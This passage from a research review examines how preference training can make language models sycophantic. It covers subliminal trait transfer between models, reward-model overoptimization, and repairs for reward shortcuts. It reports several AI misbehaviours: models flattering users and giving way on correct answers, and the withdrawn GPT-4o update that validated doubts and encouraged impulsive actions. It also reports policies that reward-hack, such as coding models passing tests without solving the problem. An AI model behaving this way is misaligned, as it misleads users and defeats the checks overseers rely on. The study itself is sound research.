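Later work shows that shared initialisation helps greatly but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students with 160 million parameters on number sequences. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students preferred the target animal more than any untreated student did, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both initialisation and the order of their pretraining data, only 19% did, and the median gain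 was 0.8 points.

Larger models show a similar contrast. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training two students on a million number sequences generated by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model instructed to love cats. The student that started from the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added parameters, and reports that the effect disappears when all the parameters are trained. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

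The OLMo 3 student did not share an initialisation with its Qwen3 teachers, yet its sycophancy rose by 20 points or more, so the theory for identical models doesn't explain Blank and colleagues' result. Ordinary text seems to carry traits between model families better than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that preference pairs selected for a hidden trait, such as sycophancy, pass it on to different student models. The traits probably transfer because replies differ in meaningful ways, such as how deferential they sound, and any well-pretrained student associates those differences with the same traits.

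### Inherited and invented sycophancy

In Blank and colleagues' experiments, one 7-billion-parameter student, trained on the same prompts each time, ended with a sycophancy rate between 0.2% and 38.1%, depending on which models wrote the replies. If the student agreed with users because a judgment was too hard for it, changing the teachers should have made little difference. Its capacity was the same every time, and it had answered all the test questions correctly before the user objected. The increase after training on Qwen3 pairs is therefore best understood as inherited from the stronger teacher, rather than as a substitute for a judgment the student had missed.

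Capacity could still affect how much sycophancy a student inherits. Fel and colleagues found that DPO raised sycophancy less in their 32-billion-parameter student than in the smaller ones. But the three students differed in more than size, so this is weak evidence that larger students inherit less of it.

Blank and colleagues measured the teachers' own rates with both types of objection, and those rates show a hint of the other kind of sycophancy.

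| Model | Gives way to a bare objection (%) | Gives way when the user names a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.2 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9 | 75.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.4 | 97.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 27.1 | 53.2 |

Qwen3-0.6B almost never abandons an answer in response to an objection alone, but a specific suggestion sways it slightly more often than it sways the model fifty times its size. In the Llama and OLMo 2 families, a specific suggestion sways the smaller model much more easily. As with the smaller Qwen3 reward model, the cause may be that a small model favors right answers only slightly over wrong ones.

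This kind of sycophancy would come from the student's weakness, so it would not require a sycophantic teacher. The figures can't establish this, because the small and large models in a family may also have had different training data. A better test would record how much probability each model gives the right answer before the user speaks, then compare small and large models that were equally confident. If the small models still gave in to the user more often, lower confidence in the right answer could not be the reason.

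## What happens when a model is trained against a flawed reward

A slight bias in a reward model can become a strong bias in the policy trained against it. Many of the biases found in reward models amount to choosing one kind of reply somewhat more than half the time. A policy trained against such a model may write that kind of reply almost every time, whether the bias came from a small model's limits, from the data or from the teacher.

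### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and a policy agrees in 20% of its replies and corrects the user in the other 80%. The reward model scores the agreeing replies 0.2 points higher and otherwise scores all the replies equally. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an agreeing reply then has only a 55% chance of being preferred to a correcting one.

The exact solution to the penalised problem weights each reply by e^(r/β), so ideal training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/β). This factor is large when β, the penalty for drift, is small.

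| Strength of the penalty, β | Factor applied to the odds | Replies that agree after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65 |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 93 |

The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the policy's own replies, the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. Going from 20% to 65% agreement adds 0.47 units of divergence. The same increase in the share of replies that notice a grieving friend's fear of being a burden would add the same amount. The penalty limits how far the policy drifts in either case, so only the reward can favor good changes over bad ones.

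### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general condition for this effect. Let p be the share of the reference model's replies that agree with the user's false belief. Let m_agree and m_correct be the averages of e^(r/β) over its agreeing and its correcting replies. Training then changes the share that agree by

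p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct) / Z, where Z = p × m_agree + (1 − p) × m_correct

Agreement increases exactly when m_agree is larger than m_correct. Under mild optimisation, this means that agreeing replies have the higher average score. Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can determine which is larger. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while nine in ten correcting replies score 0 and the tenth scores 3. With β at 2, m_agree is 1.65 and m_correct is 1.35, so agreement rises. With β at 0.5, they are 7.4 and 41, so agreement falls.

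Because of the factor p(1 − p), training changes a policy slowly if it almost never agrees with false beliefs. A reward that takes one policy from 20% agreement to 65% would take another from 2% to only 13%. Model size can therefore matter indirectly, because a small model that is less sure of the right answer may start with a higher rate of agreement, and it can then end up much more sycophantic than a large model trained against the same reward.

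Shapira and colleagues then traced the difference in scores to the people who label the data. They considered pairs in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. If the reward model can match the labellers' choice probabilities exactly, agreeing replies get the higher average score if and only if the labellers' average log-odds of choosing agreement are positive. Labellers can therefore choose agreement in most comparisons without giving it the higher average score. For example, if they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose it in 54% of comparisons overall. But their average log-odds are slightly negative, because their strong preference for correction in the tenth pair outweighs their mild preference for agreement in the other nine.

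This part of the theory assumes unlimited data and a reward model of unlimited capacity. Under those assumptions, biased labels alone are enough to produce sycophancy. A reward model that fits the labels imperfectly is guaranteed to reward agreement only if the labellers' bias exceeds a margin that grows with the fitting error. Below that margin, the reward model's errors could determine whether training makes the policy more or less sycophantic.

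The researchers tested how often real reward models score agreement above accuracy, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The researchers scored the replies with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and the share was similar for all three reward models.

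The researchers also tested the theory's prediction with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence that the reward determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain, because the two instructions may also have changed the style of the replies. Shapira and colleagues note that a reward model might favour an encouraging or unhedged tone rather than agreement itself.

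Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β × log(m_agree / m_correct), or zero if that is negative

In the first example above, λ is 0.2, equal to the unearned lead, and agreement stays at 20%. Among policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, this penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training. It does not remove sycophancy that the reference model already had. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, which requires a detector to recognise agreement during training. The policy could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing.

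### The size of the reward model

A reward model can be flawed even when its labels are perfectly consistent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this case by replacing human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its replies with the gold model.

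The proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N sampling: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

The constant a sets how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and b sets how quickly that benefit erodes. In best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at a²/4b when d = a/2b, and at twice that distance it is back to its starting value. The researchers chose this formula using N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

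They attribute *b* mainly to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, and in reinforcement learning *a* hardly changed with proxy size. Halving *b* while *a* stays the same doubles both the height of the best-of-N peak and its distance from the start.

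The gold model defined what counted as good, so its labels contained no bias for the proxies to learn. The decline therefore came from the proxies' limited capacity or limited data. The improvement with size is evidence that capacity matters. Data mattered too, since proxies of every size were barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on new comparisons withstood optimisation equally well, whatever their sizes. If so, a small reward model with enough data could be as robust as a larger one with less.

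Gao, Schulman and Hilton also varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made training stop sooner but did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They derived a rule for how much the true reward can improve, given M comparisons and a KL budget of K:

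best achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, so they can only help a policy find the best of those replies. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly with the number of draws, roughly as √log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. Once the policy's drift K exceeds roughly log M, further drift gives it more room to exploit the proxy's errors without adding any information about what is good.

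In the experiments, the best gold score grew with the number of comparisons roughly as the rule predicts, for all three proxy sizes and also when a third of the labels were wrong. Aouad and colleagues optimised by selecting or reweighting existing replies, so they have not yet tested the rule by training a policy.

Some current reward models are judges that write their verdicts in words. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) reports that larger judges of this kind produced better policies when the policy stayed at 4 billion parameters. The best judge that gave only a verdict had 14 billion parameters, so a judge larger than its policy can still be useful. Across 16 combinations of judge and policy, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for verdict-only judges and 116 for judges that reasoned first. On the usual Elo scale, a 136-point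 lead means winning about 69% of comparisons.

Among reward models that also differ in their training, a larger one is not always harder to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs that included a reply designed to exploit them, and the largest did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

### The size of the policy

A more capable policy might find flaws in a reward that a weaker one would miss. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) with small networks that controlled traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a video game. They wrote nine flawed rewards by hand and varied the networks' size by factors of a hundred to ten thousand.

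In one traffic task, the goal was to shorten the average commute, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to let a car merge onto the motorway, which briefly slowed the others. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the motorway, but it lengthened the average commute because the stopped car never arrived.

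Five of the nine rewards led to worse results on the true goal, and in four of those cases the behaviour changed abruptly at some network size. But in the video game, larger networks scored more points even though they were rewarded only for surviving while shooting as little as possible.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no such effect in language models, though they compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation against the same proxy. But the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

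Newer experiments with language models also disagree:

- In a coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size. Its measure of hacking was 0.48 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.65 for one with 14 billion.
- *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. The larger policies gave better answers according to three stronger judges. But among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited during training, the share that the stronger judges rejected grew at a similar rate for all three policies.
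- For models that answer questions about images, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less hacking in larger models. The lowest rate, 11.9%, came from combining the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, with an improved reward. Under the original reward, training still pushed that model in the wrong direction.

These results make sense if only some exploits require skill. A network has to learn that stopping one car speeds up the rest, and a coding model has to find a way to pass its tests without solving the problem. But even a very small language model can write a longer reply or open with "You're right". A larger model probably has little advantage in exploiting a reward for length or agreement, although it might find subtler ways to raise the judge's score.

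In the October 2026 experiments on written verdicts, the judge's method also affected how larger policies trained. They kept improving with a 4-billion-parameter judge that gave only a verdict, but reached their best true quality earlier in training when the judge reasoned first.

In DPO, the same network acts as both reward model and policy, so changing its size changes both at once. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, each at seven penalty strengths. Quality again rose and then fell as the models drifted further from the reference model. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter model usually peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began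 to decline almost immediately.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in each model's implicit reward could be explained by reply length. Length explained far more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones, though all three had the same training data. At every model size, it also explained more under a tight KL budget. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited room to change, relies more on simple features.

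This is some of the most direct evidence that small students favour a shortcut. But as with hedging in the two Qwen3 reward models, the small model may have learned less of the rest of the judgment. Both models could reward length equally, and length would still explain more of the variation in the small model's implicit reward. For example, if length contributes one unit of variance in each model, and all other features contribute one unit in the small model and nine in the large one, length explains 50% of the variation in the small model and 10% in the large one. Comparing how much each model's implicit reward changes per extra word would help settle the question.

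### Replies that shrank to 75 characters

In a November 2026 study, a small model's replies got much shorter, though one might expect longer replies if small models fell back on length whenever a judgment was too subtle for them. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) wanted to make a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write Chinese prose that sounded less like a machine. The model wrote eight short essays for each of 32 prompts, and a judge model compared pairs of essays twice, in opposite orders. Qian kept the pairs on which both verdicts agreed and used most of them for DPO.

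The prompts asked for about 300 characters.

| Training | Preference pairs | Median length afterwards (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 237 |
| DPO | 89 | 151 |
| DPO | 240 | 75 |
| DPO, replies within 30 characters of each other | 90 | 121 |
| DPO plus imitation of chosen replies, weight 0.3 | 240 | 173 |
| DPO plus imitation of chosen replies, weight 0.1 | 240 | 156 |

These lengths come from the paper's results table. Its text gives higher figures for the last three runs, between 170 and 246 characters, but the order is the same.

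The chosen reply was the shorter one in 68% of the agreed pairs. The replies in each training pair differed in length by at most 100 characters, but the second run cut the median reply length by 162 characters. The delta learning experiment had a similar overshoot with bold headings. The second run also trained for more steps than the first (480 versus 300), which probably contributed to the collapse.

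The data therefore determined whether the length shortcut favoured longer or shorter replies, as they did in the older datasets that favoured longer ones. The result is no evidence that small models have a built-in preference for long answers.

Brevity may not have been only a shortcut. The starting model often repeated itself, and repetition was the judge's most common reason for rejecting an essay, so shorter essays may have won partly because they repeated less. Replies also shrank when the two essays in each pair were almost equally long, which Qian attributes to colloquial writing tending to be brief. Even in those pairs, the judge chose the shorter essay 62% of the time.

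Training the model to imitate the chosen replies during DPO limited the collapse, because it rewarded essays like those in the data. A higher weight on imitation erased the improvement in style, but with a lower weight, the judge preferred the model's essays to the original model's in 77% of comparisons, counting ties as half. There were only 24 comparisons, on eight prompts. Qian trained only one size of model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger one would have separated good style from brevity.

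### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a deployed system involved a large model, GPT-4o, which was then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

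The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

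The usual checks missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update. A trial that measures whether users like a model can favour agreement, much as a reward based on their ratings can.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time. The explanation is still a plausible example of the mechanism in Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which labellers' approval of agreement becomes a reward and optimisation amplifies it.

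GPT-4o was strong enough to serve as the judge in training much smaller models, including Tülu 3, so its sycophancy is very unlikely to have come from a lack of capacity. OpenAI restored an earlier, more balanced version and attributes the difference to changes in training. A small model that flatters its users may also have learned to do so from its training, so its flattery alone is not evidence that the intended judgment was too subtle for it.

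Greater capability may make sycophancy worse. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a test of twelve models in which the larger ones were more sycophantic, and attributes this to their being better at inferring what the user believes. Small models can have another problem. A model that is unsure of the right answer agrees with the user more often, so a biased reward has more agreement to reinforce. A larger model could reduce this problem but would not correct a reward that favours agreement.

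## Attempts to remove shortcuts, and what their results imply about capacity

Most repairs for shortcuts change the training data or the loss but not the model's size, so their results are also evidence about capacity. Suppose a small reward model gets only 40% of pairs right when the longer reply is the worse one. If a repair raises that to 75%, the model already had the capacity for much of the judgment. If accuracy rises only to 50%, the repair may have removed the shortcut without teaching the model the intended rule, which could be due to a lack of either capacity or data. According to the compression account, balancing the data so that length doesn't predict which reply is better barely reduces the number of pairs a model needs to learn the intended rule.

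### Adding pairs in which the shortcut fails

To correct the biases they had measured in reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, adding training pairs in which only the rejected reply had the unwanted feature. They took pairs in which neither reply had the feature, such as technical jargon, and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. They then fine-tuned their four reward models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature.

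On average, disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The effect depended heavily on the feature.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

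Only the drops for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than noise. In every added pair, the reply with the feature is the rejected one, so a model can fit these pairs by penalising the feature everywhere. That rule works well for jargon, since a model that always rejected it would have disagreed with people on only about 21% of the test pairs, while the repaired models still disagreed on more than 33%.

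A blanket penalty on agreement can't work for sycophancy, because people chose the more agreeable reply about half the time. Whether agreement is good depends on what the user has said, and the added pairs contain no examples of good agreement.

About 1,000 pairs per feature were enough to change the models' verdicts on jargon and vagueness. This suggests that the models could already recognise both features and that their original training had done little to make them penalise either. The results are again averages over all four model sizes.

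Training on ties is less likely to teach the opposite bias. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use pairs of replies that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature, such as one reply with and without emojis. Each version counts as the winner half the time. If m is the model's score for one version minus its score for the other, the average loss on a tie is

loss = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

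which is smallest when m is zero. The push that a tie gives the model is proportional to tanh(m/2), so a tie on which the model is already indifferent has no effect. Moya and colleagues therefore pick the ties with the largest score differences, which they can find just by running the trained model on the candidates.

The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO. In one task, the preferred reply was always the safer of two. The safer reply usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. The model chose correctly 68.4% of the time after training with 500 selected ties, and 59.3% with 500 random ones. In another task, the model recommended one of two hotels. A hotel's true value depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, and seven other details served as shortcuts. When the shortcuts were reversed, the model scored 92.1% with selected ties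 and 74.6% with random ones.

A model that followed the shortcuts would have scored below 50% on both tests, so even this very small model could make a good part of each judgment. The hotel task requires weighing three numbers, while the emoji task uses real pairs about safety. The lower score on the emoji task could reflect a limit of the model or some remaining reliance on emojis, and results from only one language model size can't show which.

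### Reducing the weight of suspicious pairs

Liu and colleagues report ordinary and repaired training separately for two sizes of reward model. Their method, DynaCF, starts with variants of each chosen reply in which simple rules have neutralised formatting, wordiness or stock phrases. During training, the current reward model scores these variants against the rejected reply, which gives each pair a sensitivity s and a weight w:

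s = average change in the score difference + μ × share of variants that now lose

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Here μ sets the extra penalty for a reversed verdict. If plain formatting cuts a chosen reply's lead from 1.0 to 0.6, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the pair gets 60% of its normal weight.

The table gives results, in percent, for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The first three rows come from RM-Bench, the benchmark with easy and hard pairs. It also has normal pairs, in which the two replies have the same style.

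| Test | 4B, ordinary | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, ordinary | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pairs | 74.4 | 78.2 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| Hard pairs | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 88.7 | 90.2 | 91.3 |
| RewardBench, safety | 78.7 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 84.3 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 73.3 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, overall | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

On most of these tests, the repair helped the smaller model about as much as doubling its size would have. The smaller model also gained more than the larger one in every row. On normal pairs, where style can't decide the verdict, the two repaired models perform equally well. Much of the larger model's original advantage therefore seems to have come from relying less on shortcuts.

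The repaired 4-billion-parameter model scored 78.2% on normal pairs and 50.0% on hard pairs. A model that was guessing would score about 50% on both. This one can make most of the judgments when style is equal, but a misleading style still overturns many of them.

Some effect of size remains after the repair. The larger repaired model leads the smaller one by 4.4 points on hard pairs, and on RewardBench 2 as a whole the smaller repaired model scores below even the unrepaired larger one. Liu and colleagues suggest that smaller reward models are more vulnerable to shortcuts, but say they have not fully explored the link with capacity. Their two models also differed in the maximum text length used in training, which was 2,048 tokens for the smaller model and 4,096 for the larger.

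The smaller model's score on hard pairs also depended on when Liu and colleagues computed the weights. Computing them once before training lowered the score to 38.5%, below the result of ordinary training. Computing them once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and recomputing them throughout training gave 50.0%. Whether a pair encourages a shortcut evidently depends on what the model has learned so far, so developers can't find all such pairs by inspecting the data beforehand. Since weights computed before training lowered the score, the gain is unlikely to have come simply from giving some pairs less weight.

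### Making the score independent of a feature

Another approach is to penalise the reward model directly when its scores follow a shortcut. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this for several features at once with a method called PRISM. They measure length and variety of vocabulary by simple counts, and have GPT-4o rate qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. The training loss is then

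loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K ) + λ₂ × sum of squared correlations between r and each feature

K is close to 1 when the two replies match on the measured features and close to 0 when they differ greatly. Subtracting it makes matching pairs count for more, because they need a larger lead to reach the same loss. The change is small because λ₁ never exceeded 0.1, which raises a tied pair's training signal from 0.5 to at most 0.525. The correlation penalty may therefore account for most of the method's effect.

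An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained this way scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary model of similar size. On RM-Bench, its scores barely correlated with length, tone or sycophancy, yet it got 90.6% of the easy pairs right and only 46.9% of the hard ones. Style still determined many of its verdicts, perhaps through features that were not on the list. The list is also risky because GPT-4o's ratings included helpfulness, which a reward model should reward.

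*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a method meant to remove shortcuts without having to name them. It splits the network's internal summary of a reply into two parts and computes the score from only one. An adversary is trained to predict the verdict from the other part, and training also alters that part to make the adversary fail. This is meant to leave irrelevant properties, such as length, in the part that the score cannot use.

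An experiment testing CausalRM put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of chosen replies and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. By Curci and colleagues' formula, the phrase alone predicts 80% of those labels. In the test data, 30% of replies had the phrase, regardless of quality. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model was right on 70.6% of pairs when trained and tested without the phrase, but on 59.2% with it. CausalRM fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%.

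It is not clear why this works. The planted phrase predicts the labels better than either model's judgment does, so training strongly favors using it in the score. The paper's proof that the method finds the right features assumes data from several environments in which the shortcuts vary, but the experiment used a single altered dataset.

A second test changed a feature that should affect the score, replacing the final answer in correct mathematical solutions with a wrong one and leaving the rest unchanged. The ordinary model's score fell in 65.0% of cases and CausalRM's in 86.1%. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore lower its score for a wrong answer more reliably than it does after ordinary training, although it could do this just by noticing that the answer no longer matches the working.

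### When one bias replaces another

A repair can also succeed on its own terms and make the policy worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy by reinforcement learning against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, with a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds.

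| Measure | No penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is guessing) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Reinforcement learning without the penalty had no effect on confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test stayed the same, as did how often the policy gave in to users.

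Lamparth and colleagues attribute their results to optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Hedges add words, and many reward models already score them lower, so a length penalty increases the pressure on a policy to drop them. This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the loss of accuracy. The policy may also have left out material that helped it recall an answer, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

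A simple case shows how removing one bias can strengthen another. If a policy's features follow bell curves and the reward adds them up, training shifts the features' averages by

shift = (covariances of the features × reward weights) / β

Suppose length and confidence each have a variance of 1 and a reward weight of 1, their covariance is −0.5 (shorter replies tend to be more confident), and β is 1. Training then raises length and confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each. If the reward for length is removed, training lowers length by 0.5 and raises confidence by 1, twice as much as before, even though the reward for confidence is unchanged. If the two features were uncorrelated in this policy's replies, removing the reward for length would not affect confidence.

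The outcome of a repair therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible outcomes by what happens to the true quality of the policy's replies and to their other spurious features.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
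| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A proof shows that no score computed on a fixed set of test replies can distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every reply. The proof produces all four outcomes by changing only the starting policy, while the reward model, the repair and the test set stay the same. Testers can distinguish the outcomes by training or selecting with the reward model before and after the repair, then measuring quality and the other features in the resulting replies.

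Published repairs show the same gap. One fits a curve to score against length and subtracts it from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, and the average strength of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure pools replies to different prompts, whereas best-of-N sampling chooses among replies to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter replies higher, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the repair. On school mathematics problems, all five tended to score longer replies higher, and one model's accuracy in choosing replies fell by 3.6 points. PRISM's near-zero correlations were also calculated across a whole benchmark, which may partly explain why its accuracy on hard pairs stayed low.

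A length penalty could push value judgments towards agreement with the user, because telling someone that they behaved badly takes more explanation. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. The 3-billion-parameter policy did not become more sycophantic, but the sycophancy test measured whether it changed its answers under pressure, not whom it sided with in a dispute.

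These results make it harder to use repairs as tests of capacity. The policy answered 56% of the TriviaQA questions correctly without the penalty and 41% with it, so the drop can't mean that the questions were beyond it. A drop in accuracy after a repair is evidence of a capacity limit only if the repair has not introduced a new bias or removed something useful. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported information to rule out either problem, and none with a measurement of the confidence of the policy's replies after training.

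### Giving the student a better signal

Developers can make the intended judgment easier to learn instead of discouraging a shortcut. A verdict does not record how much better the chosen reply is, so a reply that is slightly more informative and one that avoids serious harm get the same label. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses preference-aligned distillation to pass on the size of the difference.

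The student writes four replies to a prompt, and the teacher scores each one:

score = (1 − α) × average log-probability per token + α × log(probability of picking the reply)

The first term measures how likely the teacher is to write the reply. The second comes from showing the teacher all four replies as a multiple-choice question. Gu and colleagues set α to 0.8. They convert the scores into probabilities for all 24 possible rankings of the four replies and train the student to match them. If the teacher's scores for two replies are almost equal, both orders get similar probabilities, and the student learns that the difference is small.

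The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge.

| Training | Gemma 2 student (2B), 9B teacher | Llama 3.2 student (3B), 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 27.8 |
| DPO on the teacher's verdicts | 43.8 | 31.4 |
| The teacher's single best ranking | 46.1 | 32.7 |
| The teacher's probabilities for all rankings | 49.6 | 33.6 |
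| The teacher itself | 55.3 | 37.0 |

DPO had not brought either student to its limit, since a richer signal from the same teacher improved both further. But most of the Gemma student's gain depended on the multiple-choice question. Without it, the full set of probabilities raised the win rate to only 41.6%, and the single ranking to 40.4%. More accurate judgments from the teacher helped more than information about how strong those judgments were.

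Changing the teacher had an even larger effect. The Llama student's win rate rose from 33.6% with its Llama teacher to 52.0% with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as its teacher, while ordinary DPO gave 49.4%. A student can thus appear to have reached its own limit when its teacher is limiting it. However, these results are for general instructions, and a judge model's preferences are partly about style.

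Written reasons and principles might help a small student more than probabilities do, but neither of the closest experiments can show whether they do. Chakraborty and colleagues did not train a comparison student on the verdicts alone, and in Kundu and colleagues' work only the judge saw the written principles.

### What each repair requires

The repairs differ in what developers must already know and in how well the experiments cover different sizes.

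| Repair | What developers need | Model sizes tested (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | A named feature and a model that can add it to a reply | 2, 3, 8 and 27 billion, reported as an average |
| Ties | A way to change a spurious feature without changing quality | 1 billion |
| DynaCF | Rules that change only the surface of a reply | 4 and 8 billion, both with an unrepaired comparison |
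| PRISM | A list of shortcuts and a way to measure them | 8 billion |
| CausalRM | No knowledge of the shortcut | 1.5, 7 and 72 billion, with an unrepaired comparison only at 7 billion |
| Preference-aligned distillation | The teacher's token probabilities | Students of 1.5, 2 and 3 billion |

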